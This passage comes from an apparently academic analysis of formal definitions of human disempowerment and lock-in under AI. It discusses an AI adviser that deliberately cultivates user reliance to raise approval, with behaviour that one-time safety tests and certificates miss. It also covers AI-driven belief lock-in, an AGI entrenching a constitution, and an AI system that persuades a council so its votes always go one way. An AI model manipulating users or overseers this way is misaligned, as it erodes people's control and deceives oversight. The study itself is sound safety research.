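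The floor also depends on the past because the index is measured relative to year 0. A value of 0.6 means 60 per cent of the influence people had then. Suppose the statisticians reset the index to 1 every ten years, perhaps because the basket of measurements has gone out of date. The published figure then never falls below 0.82, so the alarm never goes off, although people lose influence at the same rate as before. The floor works only if someone keeps the original baseline and can still compare the present with it.

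Someone must also know that 0.6 is a high enough threshold. Kulveit and colleagues treat the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as another open question. If the decline becomes self-reinforcing at 0.7, the alarm comes eight years late. Whoever responds in year 26 has only 59 per cent of their original influence. The 30 per cent limit on cumulative loss must also be well chosen, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer traces over states.

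In the recovering society, the index stays below 0.6 until year 45, so the alarm sounds throughout 44 years of improvement. If the floor is an invariant that an AI system must satisfy, no policy can satisfy it there, because the starting state already violates it. The specification therefore rejects policies that restore people's influence along with those that destroy what remains of it.

The table shows two societies at 0.49 in year 35, heading in opposite directions. How they reached that level may not matter for people's situation that year, but the index leaves out whatever is moving them in different directions (who owns what, who staffs the police, what the law allows). A floor on the index therefore limits how little influence people can end up with, but doesn't determine whether they are losing it.

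### An adviser that people come to rely on

The decline in the index was stipulated, but Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, derives a similar decline from the incentives of an AI adviser. He starts from "boxing", the idea of making an AI system safe by letting it answer questions but not act. The person can always ignore the answers. But suppose someone starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows each turn and could not find the route alone. She still wants to get to the same places, but she overrules the assistant less often.

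The model has two quantities that change from round to round. One is the state of the person's task, x, such as where she is. The other is the *influence coefficient* ε, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice. In round t the adviser sends a message mₜ, and then:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn from the probability distribution on the right. The person does what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − εₜ, which gives the distribution T₀, and does what the message directs with probability εₜ, which gives D.

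The second equation describes how reliance changes. Here η(m) is how strongly a message builds reliance. A flattering or habit-forming message has a high η, and a plain answer may have an η of zero. The factor 1 − εₜ is the room left for reliance to grow, and δ is the rate at which it fades. If every message builds reliance at the same rate η, then ε approaches η/(η + δ). If reliance never fades, so that δ = 0, the equation becomes

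1 − εₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)(1 − εₜ).

The share of behaviour that is still the person's own thus shrinks by a fixed percentage each round. When η is 0.02 and ε starts at 0, this share follows the same curve as the declining index.

### Power as what a person can guarantee

To measure the loss, Oberman needs a definition of human power. He uses the value that a person can secure whatever the adviser says. Let u be a utility function, which assigns each combination of state and action a payoff between 0 and 1. Payoffs in later rounds count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 per round, so the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). The guaranteed value is

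W_u(x, ε) = max_π min_σ V_u^{π,σ}(x, ε).

Here π is the person's policy, σ is the adviser's, and V_u^{π,σ} is the expected total payoff when they follow these policies. The person picks the policy that does best if the adviser then chooses the messages that are worst for her. Her policy applies when she does not comply, and it may not depend on the messages. The calculation holds ε fixed at its current level. Her power is the collection of these values, one for each u.

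Because guaranteed value is a minimum, an adviser's ability to do harm counts even if the adviser never uses it. Oberman takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. If an adviser only ever recommends what a person would have done anyway, she does as well as she would alone. But her guaranteed value is still lower at a high ε than at a low one, because she could not protect herself if the advice changed.

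Oberman proves that raising ε never raises W_u, for any u. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do on her own, which is realistic for a system that can write any text. He also proves that the loss relative to what she could achieve with no adviser is at most ε/(1 − γ)².

His *disempowerment index* uses the person at the start of the relationship as its reference:

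Disₜ = V_alone(x₀) − E[V_beh(t)]

V_alone(x₀) is what the initial person, with her initial utility u₀, could have achieved from her initial state without any adviser. V_beh(t) is the value, by the same utility, of going on from round t with the adviser's actual policy and the current ε. E is the average over the possible courses of events. The index splits into three parts:

- The *displacement term*, E[V_alone(x₀) − V_alone(xₜ)], measures how much worse her situation has become even if the adviser vanished now.
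- The *channel term*, E[V_alone(xₜ) − W(xₜ, εₜ)], measures how much she can no longer guarantee because she follows advice.
- A credit, which is subtracted, measures how much better the actual adviser treats her than the worst possible one would.

In this model, ε is part of the state, so one snapshot of x and ε is enough to calculate what a person can guarantee from then on. That counts against the thesis in its broadest form. But the snapshot does not determine the displacement term, Disₜ. Two people can be in the same bad situation with the same ε, one because the adviser steered them there from a good situation and the other because they started there. Disₜ is large for the first person and zero for the second.

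### When it pays to build reliance

Whether an adviser would try to raise ε depends on what it is rewarded for. Oberman assumes that its reward in each round is the user's approval, and that users who rely on the adviser more also approve more. Approval is then q(m) + αε, where q(m) depends on the message and α is how much reliance adds to approval. The two relevant kinds of message are *Answer* and *Cultivate*. *Answer* is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. *Cultivate* builds reliance at rate η but is slightly less useful, which lowers immediate approval by c.

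Cultivating is therefore an investment, and for δ = 0 the calculation is short. One cultivating message costs c now and raises ε by η(1 − ε). This adds αη(1 − ε) to approval in every later round, which is worth αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) after discounting. Starting from ε = 0, the investment pays if that exceeds c, which means that γ must exceed

γ\* = c / (αη + c).

As ε grows, there is less room for further growth, and the investment stops paying once ε reaches

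ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ).

Oberman's threshold theorem confirms that this reasoning gives the best policy. If γ is at most γ\*, the best policy is always to answer. If γ is higher, it is to cultivate in every round until ε reaches ε̂, and to answer from then on. As γ approaches 1, ε̂ does too, so a sufficiently patient adviser ends up directing nearly everything the person does. When reliance fades, the threshold for γ becomes c/(αη + c(1 − δ)), but there is no exact formula for when to stop cultivating.

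In his example, a person chooses in each round between a hard but worthwhile task, which has value 1 to her, and an easy alternative, which has value 0. Alone, she always picks the hard task. Both of the adviser's messages recommend the easy one, so she can guarantee herself only 1 − ε per round. Let α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01. Then γ\* is about 0.909, so an adviser with γ = 0.95 is patient enough to cultivate. No single message raises ε by more than 0.01, but by the formulas this adviser sends 64 cultivating messages in a row, after which ε is about 0.47. With γ = 0.99, the adviser sends 229, and ε reaches about 0.90.

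Now suppose that the relationship consists of separate sessions, and that ε returns to 0 after each. A cultivating message in the first round of a 15-round session adds 0.01 to approval in each of the 14 remaining rounds. After discounting, this is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than the cost of 0.1. In a 16-round session the sum has one more term and comes to about 0.102, which is more than the cost. The best policy for the adviser therefore never cultivates in sessions of 15 rounds, and does in sessions of 16. The exact break-even length is

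τ\* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ ≈ 15.6.

The switch is sharp, but its immediate effect is small. In a 16-round session, cultivating is worthwhile only in the first round, so ε never exceeds 0.01. The adviser and its reward are identical in both cases, and only the session length determines which way the adviser behaves, so a test of the AI system alone could not reveal its behavior in advance.

### Certificates, caps and resets

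Suppose a safety team checks the adviser once, at deployment. It finds that the user currently ignores the advice, so ε, the probability that she complies, is 0. The team then certifies that no message can change the probabilities of her next action and its result by more than the current value of ε. Oberman proves that this certificate remains valid forever and guarantees almost nothing. Every possible message satisfies the condition, because advice that she follows with probability ε cannot change those probabilities by more than ε. The condition therefore continues to hold while the adviser's messages raise ε.

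The result depends partly on how Oberman defines the certificate, since the limit rises with ε. But a fixed limit on each message would not reveal the build-up either. A message that recommends exactly what a person was going to do anyway does not change her behaviour, but it can still strengthen her habit of complying. Oberman also shows that no bound based only on the value of ε at deployment can work. For any certified level below 1, and any fraction of the maximum loss, there is a γ at which the loss eventually exceeds that fraction. A certificate that ignores how long the relationship lasts therefore cannot rule out a large loss, though the loss need not be large in every deployment.

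He then examines two safeguards that do not depend on the conversation. The first is a *cap*, which keeps ε at or below some level in every round, whatever the adviser says. This invariant limits the channel term to at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.95 and a cap of 0.02, the person can lose at most 8 of a possible 20 units of guaranteed value. With a cap of 0.05 or more, the bound is at least 20 units, which is the most she could lose without a cap.

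A cap on ε does not limit the displacement term. Oberman shows this with a world that has a good state and a bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one. The adviser always directs the person towards the bad state, and ε is exactly at the cap. With a cap of 0.02, the probability that she is still in the good state after t rounds is 0.98ᵗ, which is 0.49 after 35 rounds. She will almost certainly end up in the bad state eventually, even though ε never exceeds the cap.

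How serious the loss looks depends on when it is measured. Discounted to the day of deployment, the expected loss in this example is about 5.5 of 20 units, because the bad state tends to arrive late. The displacement term measures her loss as of round t, which approaches all 20 units.

The other safeguard is a *reset*, which returns ε to a baseline after a fixed number of rounds, for example by wiping the assistant's memory. If the sessions are shorter than τ\* and the baseline is 0, the adviser has no incentive to cultivate. But an adviser that cultivated for some other reason could still raise ε to 0.13 within a 15-round session in the example, or higher if the user was trusting to begin with. A reset also does not reverse displacement. Assuming that wiping the assistant's memory returns ε to the baseline is a strong assumption, because ε describes the user's habit, which she may keep after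 the wipe.

The cap and the reset serve different purposes, so neither replaces the other. A cap that allows at least one cultivating message does not remove the incentive to send it. A cap also limits good advice, and a reset erases the memory that makes an assistant useful.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature. It uses one number for all of a person's trust, although she may trust an assistant about routes and not about medicine. Reliance grows at the same rate whether or not the advice is good. The person either complies or does what she would have done anyway, so she cannot use the advice to make her own plan, for example by inferring from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. A person who could do this could guarantee at least as much, but it is an open question whether her power would also fall steadily as ε rises. Oberman also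 assumes that reliance and approval are linked, and the whole incentive depends on that link.

The model also leaves out two ways in which people might lose more than the index measures. The adviser may change what the person wants, which makes it questionable to measure her loss by her original utility. Her skills may also fade with disuse, like those of the driver who can no longer find her way, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore them. The index misses this loss because it assumes she could still take over with the skills she had at the start.

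Finally, the results concern one person and one adviser. A cap works only if the conversation cannot change it, so someone outside the conversation has to set and enforce it. Oberman points out that, for society as a whole, the institutions that would do this are made up of people who use such advisers themselves.

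## Lock-in as the loss of reachable futures

In Oberman's two-state example, the person ends up in a bad state that nobody can leave. People who only lose a share of influence may later win it back. Whether they can win it back depends on what can still happen, so a definition of lock-in has to refer to the paths leading from a state.

### A definition in terms of paths

Let p describe the futures in question, for example "people have replaced the constitution". A state is locked in with respect to p if no path from it reaches p. In CTL this is ¬EF p, or equivalently AG ¬p (on every path, p stays false forever). A system is free from lock-in with respect to p if every reachable state has some path to p, which is AG EF p. The resettability condition for the water tank was the special case where p is "the level is 1".

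Lock-in in this strict sense is permanent. If any later state had a path to p, the locked-in state would have one too, through that later state. So once EF p becomes false on a trace, it stays false. People lose the option when EF p changes from true to false. If p was unreachable from the start, AG EF p is also false, but no option has been lost.

As the tank showed, a trace that never reaches p may still have been able to reach it, so AG EF p is not a trace property. Gordon proves in lectures at Cambridge that no LTL formula expresses it. Tripakis (2019) describes, in the lecture slides *Formal Specification*, a system that can always recover from a fault, although one of its traces stays in the fault state forever.

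A possibility can matter even if nobody uses it. Lamport notes in *Proving Possibility Properties* that, for ordinary software, it seems pointless to prove that a user might press the q key and that a q might then appear on the screen. In his comments on the paper, he explains that such proofs check the model. If nobody can press the buttons in a mathematical model of a cash machine and its user, the model is wrong. Possibility also matters for human control because people value the option itself. Citizens who could amend their constitution but never do are freer than citizens who cannot, even if the two countries have identical histories.

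### Two cities with the same public record

Suppose a city holds a public consultation (a) and then builds either a bridge (b) or a tunnel (c). In the first city, officials secretly sign a binding contract with a bridge builder or a tunnel builder on the day the consultation opens. In the second city, they sign nothing until it closes. The possible steps are:

- First city: start → a₁ → b, and start → a₂ → c
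- Second city: start → a → b, and start → a → c

From the outside, a₁ and a₂ look the same. Each city therefore has exactly two possible public records, "a then b" and "a then c".

During the consultation in the second city, EF b and EF c are both true. In the first city one of them is false, so residents who argue for a tunnel while the city is in a₁ cannot succeed. The formula AG (a → (EF b ∧ EF c)) is true only of the second city.

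AG EF b is false in both cities, because no path leads to a bridge once there is a tunnel, so it does not separate them. Any choice with permanent results eventually closes off the alternatives, and the cities differ only in when that happens. *Emergency kit for CTL* (Laroussinie, 2025) gives a pair of systems that AG EF p does separate. One system waits for any number of steps, possibly forever, and if p ever becomes true, it stays true. The other does the same, but it can also enter a second waiting state that looks like the first and has no way out. Both systems have the same observable traces, but only the first satisfies AG EF p.

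Any specification that depends only on the set of observable traces therefore holds for both cities or for neither. This includes every trace property, every HyperLTL formula, and any other hyperproperty of the public records, however many records it compares. Even an auditor with a complete list of everything the newspapers could print could not tell which city had already decided.

The verdict can change if each trace records the full state, which here includes the contract. The first city's traces are then (a, bridge contract) → b and (a, tunnel contract) → c, while both of the second city's traces pass through (a, no contract). To test for lock-in, we compare a city's traces through each consultation state. At least one must lead to a bridge and at least one to a tunnel. The second city passes this test, but the first fails because no trace through (a, bridge contract) leads to a tunnel.

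Tripakis notes in a footnote that we could in principle reconstruct how a system branches from all its linear behaviours. Laroussinie's pair shows that this fails if the behaviours record only what an observer sees. A single trace is not enough even if it records full states, because (a, no contract) → b could also come from a third city, where officials without a contract always build a bridge.

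Laroussinie also states that, if every state has finitely many successors, two systems satisfy the same CTL formulas exactly when they are *bisimilar*. This means that their states, including the initial ones, can be paired so that paired states look the same and each step from either one has a matching step from the other, leading again to a pair. The two cities are not bisimilar because a can lead to a tunnel and a₁ cannot. An engineer who simplifies a world model by merging states that look alike can therefore hide a lock-in, unless the simplified model is bisimilar to the original.

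### A belief that stops responding to evidence

In the first city, the missing variable was a document, but it can also be the way people influence one another. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which people learn from a language model while its developers train it on what people write. Their introduction describes lock-in as a state where some ideas, values or beliefs hold "a dominant and persistent position", while their formal section describes it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. These are different properties, because a belief can persist on the actual trace even though people could still have changed their minds.

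In their model, one language model and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number μ. In each round, every agent takes a noisy measurement of μ. An agent's confidence is its *precision*, the reciprocal of the variance, and t measurements with variance σ² give a precision of t/σ². Each person then adds the language model's latest belief as if it were independent evidence, with its precision multiplied by a trust level λ₂. The language model adds each person's belief in the same way, with trust level λ₁. Their total precisions are

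q_person(t+1) = (t+1)/σ² + λ₂ q_model(t)

q_model(t+1) = (t+1)/σ² + (N − 1) λ₁ q_person(t)

and each agent's combined belief is the average of its sources, weighted by precision.

The error is double counting. A person's opinion goes into the language model and comes back two rounds later looking like fresh evidence. This loop multiplies the group's confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the echoes fade and the measurements determine the belief. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while the precision from measurements grows only linearly. New measurements then carry less and less weight, and the belief settles wherever the early noise left it.

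Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold is exactly (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. The combined beliefs converge to μ with probability 1 at or below this value, and with probability 0 above it. (The printed theorem refers to the average of an agent's own measurements, which always converges to μ, but the proof concerns the combined belief.) They also ran 15 simulations at each of three values. The beliefs approached the truth at 0.9, approached it with too much confidence at 1.0, and converged to a false value in every run at 1.1. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 cross the threshold, though Qiu and colleagues note that people may put less trust in a source as the group behind it grows.

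Two hypothetical populations, each with 100 people and one language model, have identical beliefs after round 10. The true value is 0 and σ is 1. For simplicity, everyone's own measurements average 0 in every round, but every combined belief is 1, with a precision of 100 for each person and 1,000 for the language model. The only difference is that both trust levels are 0.09 in the first population and 0.11 in the second, which gives factors of 0.81 and 1.21. After 50 more rounds, people in the first population believe 0.002, while people in the second believe 0.48, and their belief never falls below 0.45.

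At round 10, the two populations have the same beliefs and confidence, but their futures differ because their dynamics differ. No condition on beliefs and confidence alone can therefore identify the population that will stay wrong.

Even the second population can escape the false belief if its trust can change. If its trust levels dropped to 0.09 after those 50 rounds, its error would fall below 0.1 within another 50. Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to trust that varies over time and find that false beliefs still persist if trust changes slowly enough and the factor stays above some constant greater than 1. Whether the false belief is locked in therefore depends on whether the world model allows people to become more sceptical.

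### Evidence from simulations and chat logs

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with language models. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play both 100 people with opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and an authority whom these people consulted. The authority had no knowledge beyond the group's opinions. After each consultation, the simulated people revised their opinions, and GPT-4.1 placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 over 200 rounds. One topic was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The average opinion on it rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9.

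The instructions probably account for some of this, because they described the authority as an expert and required an unambiguous stance, which discourages opinions in the middle. The simulation also introduced no new evidence, so it could not show whether evidence would have changed anyone's mind. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose simulations that include new evidence.

To study real usage, they analysed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. The main analysis covers concepts in users' messages that relate to morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should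 fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a version of ChatGPT trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

The evidence for the first prediction was mixed. Diversity fell significantly among messages to GPT-4 but rose significantly among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The second prediction had stronger support. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three version changes with enough data, though for one of them the result depended on the measure of diversity. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were significant, and the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

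Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why diversity drops. Even a clear drop would not establish lock-in, because diversity is a property of what people wrote, and a group whose interests have narrowed may still be able to broaden them again.

### Impossible, too expensive or merely unlikely

Strictly speaking, not even the second population is locked in. The measurement noise follows a bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit, so an extreme measurement could bring the belief back to the truth in any round. If p means "the belief is within 0.01 of μ", then EF p is true in every state. The same problem arises in any model that gives every event at least a tiny chance.

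Most of what people call lock-in is not strict either. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) defines a change as practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. One of its examples is electricity, because giving it up would very likely kill many people by disrupting healthcare and trade. Another is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which is still in use although many people think other layouts are better. A world without QWERTY is still reachable, but getting there would take a lot of effort.

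A formal version assigns each step an amount of resources and requires a path to p that uses at most some budget C in total. Lock-in then comes in degrees, and it is strict when no budget is large enough. Unlike strict lock-in, practical lock-in can end, since a group that lacks the resources for a change today may have them in 50 years.

Other definitions use probability. *What is lock in*, a collection of definitions, includes one on which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition can disagree sharply with AG EF p. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first year, and this chance halves every year as its technology improves. The probability that it survives forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 per cent. A regime with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of falling each year will almost certainly fall eventually.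 Yet EF p stays true for both regimes as long as they last, because each could fall in any year.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), prefers a probabilistic definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they count a feature of the world as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before and much less so afterwards. For example, it might matter permanently whether the United States or China dominates the world after the development of superintelligent AI, even if the winner's system of government keeps changing. The range of likely futures has then narrowed, although no single regime is inescapable. MacAskill concedes that this definition does not sharply separate lock-in from other lasting effects of history, because "notable" has no exact meaning.

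If we define lock-in by uncertainty, we must also specify whose uncertainty we mean. In the first city, the officials know the outcome as soon as they sign, but newspaper readers learn it only when construction starts. To date the lock-in correctly, we have to measure the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the full state.

### Possible for whom?

MacAskill also objects to definitions based on inescapability, because some central cases of lock-in involve rulers who could change course at any time but never will. If p is "the country has a new constitution", EF p is true under a dictator who could grant one tomorrow, so AG EF p may hold even though everyone else is powerless.

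Part of the answer is to state whose ability counts. We can require that a group of people H has a strategy that leads to p whatever everyone else does. Logicians write this as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ F p in *alternating-time temporal logic*. Under the dictator, EF p is true but ⟨⟨citizens⟩⟩ F p is false, so the citizens are locked in even though the dictator is not.

Technological lock-in often has this form. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises work by the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that people can be better off choosing an inferior product that everyone uses than a superior one that few do. This is because users learn from one another, compatible products become more useful, and mass production lowers costs. No single user can end the lock-in, though all of them together could. Hila sees a similar pattern when people accept AI output without checking it. This saves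 each person effort, but if everyone does it, shared standards of evidence decline and everyone is worse off. Hila treats such outcomes as metastable, meaning they last until some quantity passes a threshold, for example when errors become frequent enough to destroy users' trust.

Institutions could become much harder to escape. MacAskill, following Finnveden and colleagues, describes how a dominant power could entrench a constitution with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The power would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and the military, and store copies of it in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, the power could reload the original to check that they had kept to their purpose. In a world model that includes such a system, the system's policy is fixed, so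 there is no path on which it chooses to stop enforcing the constitution. If it also blocks every attempt at change, EF p is false even by the strict definition.

Locking in values may not require force. Until now, values have changed partly because rulers died and children grew up to disagree with their parents. MacAskill argues that digital minds need not age, and that a regime could design its future citizens to endorse it. Such citizens might have the power to replace the constitution, which would make ⟨⟨citizens⟩⟩ F p true, but they would never want to use it, so they count as locked in only under a probabilistic definition.

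AI systems could have this effect without anyone intending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a system that decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; otherwise, he returns to his original outlook. Suppose the developers record Bob's preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist, and train the system to satisfy those preferences from then on. Its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step, so he never changes back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". One step without such content would return him to his original outlook, so EF p is true if the AI's actions are left open, and false once the policy is fixed. Adding Bob's preferences to the state makes the problem visible but, as Carroll and colleagues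 point out, does not settle which of his preferences the system should serve.

### Lock-in that people want

People sometimes want to make certain futures unreachable. Few would object if no path led back to legal slavery, and constitutions protect basic rights so that a temporary majority cannot remove them. If freedom from lock-in required AG EF p for every p, such protections would violate it.

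Requiring AG EF p for every p would also be impossible to satisfy. If p is "humanity is extinct", AG EF p requires that extinction always remain reachable. But no path leads from extinction to a state with living people, so AG EF p is then false for "people are alive". More generally, AG EF p requires that the system never reach a state from which p is unreachable. If abolishing elections would make it impossible ever to change the government again, then keeping a change of government always possible requires that nobody can ever abolish elections. AG EF p can therefore directly imply a lock-in that people want, such as the permanent inability to abolish elections.

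A specification must therefore list the futures it keeps open, and the logic does not supply the list. Someone has to decide to include a new constitution and exclude slavery, and people in a few centuries may regret some of the choices. Commitments with an end date reduce this risk. MacAskill thinks some treaties enforced by AGI would benefit both sides without having to last indefinitely, and Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. A 20-year ban on p satisfies AG EF p, provided that p is reachable afterwards and nobody can use the 20 years to make the ban permanent.

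MacAskill also worries that competition between cultures will favour those that entrench themselves, and wants institutions that can limit this competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts this remedy more than the diagnosis. He points out that it takes a central power strong enough to halt change for a while. People could then be unable to escape that power. A specification that relies on an institution to keep futures open should therefore include in its list a future where people have replaced that institution.

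## Human influence as a comparison between actual and alternative traces

A future can stay reachable even when people have no say in whether it happens. Suppose a town council votes each month on whether trams should run at night, and an AI system operates the trams. In one version, the system runs night trams in exactly the months when the council votes for them. In another, it runs them every month, whatever the vote. The council happens to vote for them every time.

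In both towns, the council then votes yes every month and the trams run, so the two traces match in every state. Yet only the council with the obedient system controls the trams. Any list of "control lost" states that includes the unresponsive town's situation also includes the obedient town's, and no condition on the actual trace can distinguish the two towns either.

The requirement that the trams match the vote in every possible trace is an invariant. It distinguishes the two systems, because the unresponsive one can reach a month with a no vote and running trams. But a persuasive system satisfies this invariant and still leaves the council no way to end the night service. The system obeys every vote, but talks to the members beforehand and, whenever a majority leans towards no, changes enough minds to produce a yes.

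### An intervener who never has to act

The persuasive system resembles Black, a character in a thought experiment from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). The paper argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He can predict what Jones will decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two choices. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will use a threat, a potion or hypnosis to make him decide for it. Jones decides for it on his own, so Black does nothing.

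Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible, because everything happened as it would have without Black. But he also says that "what action he performs is not up to him". *Responsibility and Control* (1982) takes up this difference between being responsible and having control, and argues that responsibility need not require control. People could therefore be responsible for everything that happens and still have lost control of it.

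*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the objection that Black leaves Jones a small alternative, because Jones can still twitch or not twitch. Frankfurt replies that a twitch is at most a precursor of a decision and has no moral significance. The objection shows that a formal specification must state which outcome matters. Under the persuasive system, the members' leanings affect whether the system has to lobby anyone, but not whether the trams run. If we count such details as outcomes, we will find human influence almost everywhere.

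### Power that stays unused

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes people who are unfree although nobody interferes with them. Interfering in someone's choice means removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so. Domination requires only the power to interfere more or less at will. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks freely only because the employer permits it, so in Pettit's view she has latitude but not liberty. A person can be dominated without knowing it, and may learn only afterwards that someone had this power over them.

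Black would have stopped Jones if he had leaned the other way, so the result did not depend on Jones. The employer, by contrast, would have let the worker say something else, so her speech does depend on her choice as long as we hold the employer's attitude fixed. That dependence disappears only if the employer becomes less generous. An obedient AI system could be in the employer's position if it follows the votes today but could stop whenever its goals changed. In that case, the council has control if the world model fixes an obedient policy forever, but not if the policy can change at any time and nobody can prevent it.

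Whether a system counts as having taken control depends on how many possible attitudes the model includes. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that the idea of a "mere capacity to interfere" is ambiguous. On one reading it is far too broad, and on the other it reduces to a view based on actual interference. The tram example raises the same dilemma. If the model includes every policy that the system is physically capable of following, then any sufficiently capable system counts as having already taken control. If it includes only the current policy, the account reduces to ordinary dependence.

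Pettit's position lies in between, because he counts only unchecked power, and a check need not be perfect. Social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to let people look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. For the trams, the check might be the council's ability to replace the system. The model should then include the policy changes that this check would not prevent.

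### Formulas for influence

Let o mean that night trams run this month. In a town where only the council's behaviour can vary, people have lost all influence over the trams if every trace has the same service:

∀π. ∀π′. G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

This is a 2-safety form of noninterference, with the council's behaviour as the secret input and the trams as the public output. The obedient system violates it, while the unresponsive and persuasive systems satisfy it. Votes do not appear in the formula, so we do not have to decide whether the council's real choice is its vote or what the members wanted before the system talked to them.

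Now suppose that storms sometimes stop the trams, whichever system is in charge. The unresponsive system then has one trace where the council votes yes, the weather is calm and the trams run, and another where the council votes no, a storm arrives and the trams stop. The votes differ and the services differ, although the votes had no effect. To avoid giving the council credit for the weather, we should compare only traces with the same storms. Let e mean that there is a storm this month, and define

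D(π, π′) = (e_π ↔ e_π′) U ((e_π ↔ e_π′) ∧ ¬(o_π ↔ o_π′))

In words, there is a month in which the two traces have different services, although their storms have been the same up to and including that month. Three conditions follow:

- No influence: ∀π. ∀π′. ¬D(π, π′)
- Influence somewhere: ∃π. ∃π′. D(π, π′)
- Influence everywhere: ∀π. G ∃π′. D(π, π′)

In a real application, e must cover every factor other than human actions, including equipment failures and any random numbers the AI system uses. If the modeller leaves one out, the formulas count its effects as human influence.

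"No influence" is a 2-safety property, and "influence somewhere" is its negation, so one suitable pair of traces is enough to prove "influence somewhere". *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) introduces the term *k-observable* for hyperproperties that a set of at most k finite traces can confirm. "Influence somewhere" is therefore 2-observable. It is a very weak property, because a system that obeys the council's first vote and ignores all later ones satisfies it.

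"Influence everywhere" excludes that system because it requires that, at every point of every trace, some other continuation from there has the same storms but a different service. The formula needs HyperCTL\* because ∃π′ comes after G. A HyperLTL formula would fix π′ once for the whole trace, and a single alternative cannot branch off again every month.

As it stands, even the obedient system fails this condition. On one of its traces the storms never end, and no vote can make any difference. Nobody expects a council to overrule the weather, so we can restrict the condition to traces on which calm months keep returning:

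∀π. ((G F ¬e_π) → G ∃π′. D(π, π′))

The condition also has no deadline. In a town without storms, a system that acted on one vote per century would satisfy it, so a specification should include a time limit by which the services in the actual and alternative traces must differ.

The branching-time CTL formula AG (EX o ∧ EX ¬o) is simpler because it does not compare traces, but it does not rule out the unresponsive system. It requires that, at every point, it is possible for trams to run next month and possible for them not to. The unresponsive system satisfies this because next month may be stormy or calm, and the weather can determine whether trams run. Excluding the effect of the weather requires comparing traces in which the weather is the same.

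The quantifier ∀π can also express Pettit's concern. If e includes changes in the system's policy, "influence everywhere" must hold even on traces where the system becomes unresponsive. It fails on those traces because, after the change, no alternative trace with the same e has a different service.

### Causing an outcome without controlling it

Comparing traces with the same storms is one way to answer the counterfactual question of what would have happened if the council had acted differently. Another is to use a *structural causal model*, in which equations determine some variables from others and the values of the *exogenous* variables come from outside the model. One keeps the exogenous values, sets the vote to "no", and recalculates everything that depends on the vote. If the system is deterministic once its inputs are fixed, and the council is free to vote either way, the two methods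 agree, because the recalculation gives the trace that the system would produce with the same storms and a different vote.

They disagree about the persuasive system. Setting the vote to "no" by hand bypasses the persuasion, so the trams stop in the recalculated history, as if the council had control. But the system has no trace in which the council votes "no". To get the right answer from the structural model, we have to change what the members wanted before the system approached them.

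We can also ask what caused the outcome on one particular trace. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* can answer this even when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the AI system obeys a "yes" vote but has a fallback that runs the trams after a "no" vote. The council votes yes, the trams run, and the fallback stays idle. The trams would also have run after a "no" vote, so by a plain counterfactual test the vote made no difference. Halpern and Pearl therefore let us hold some variables at their actual values, which they call a *contingency*. If we hold the fallback idle, a "no" vote would have stopped the trams, so the "yes" vote was a cause.

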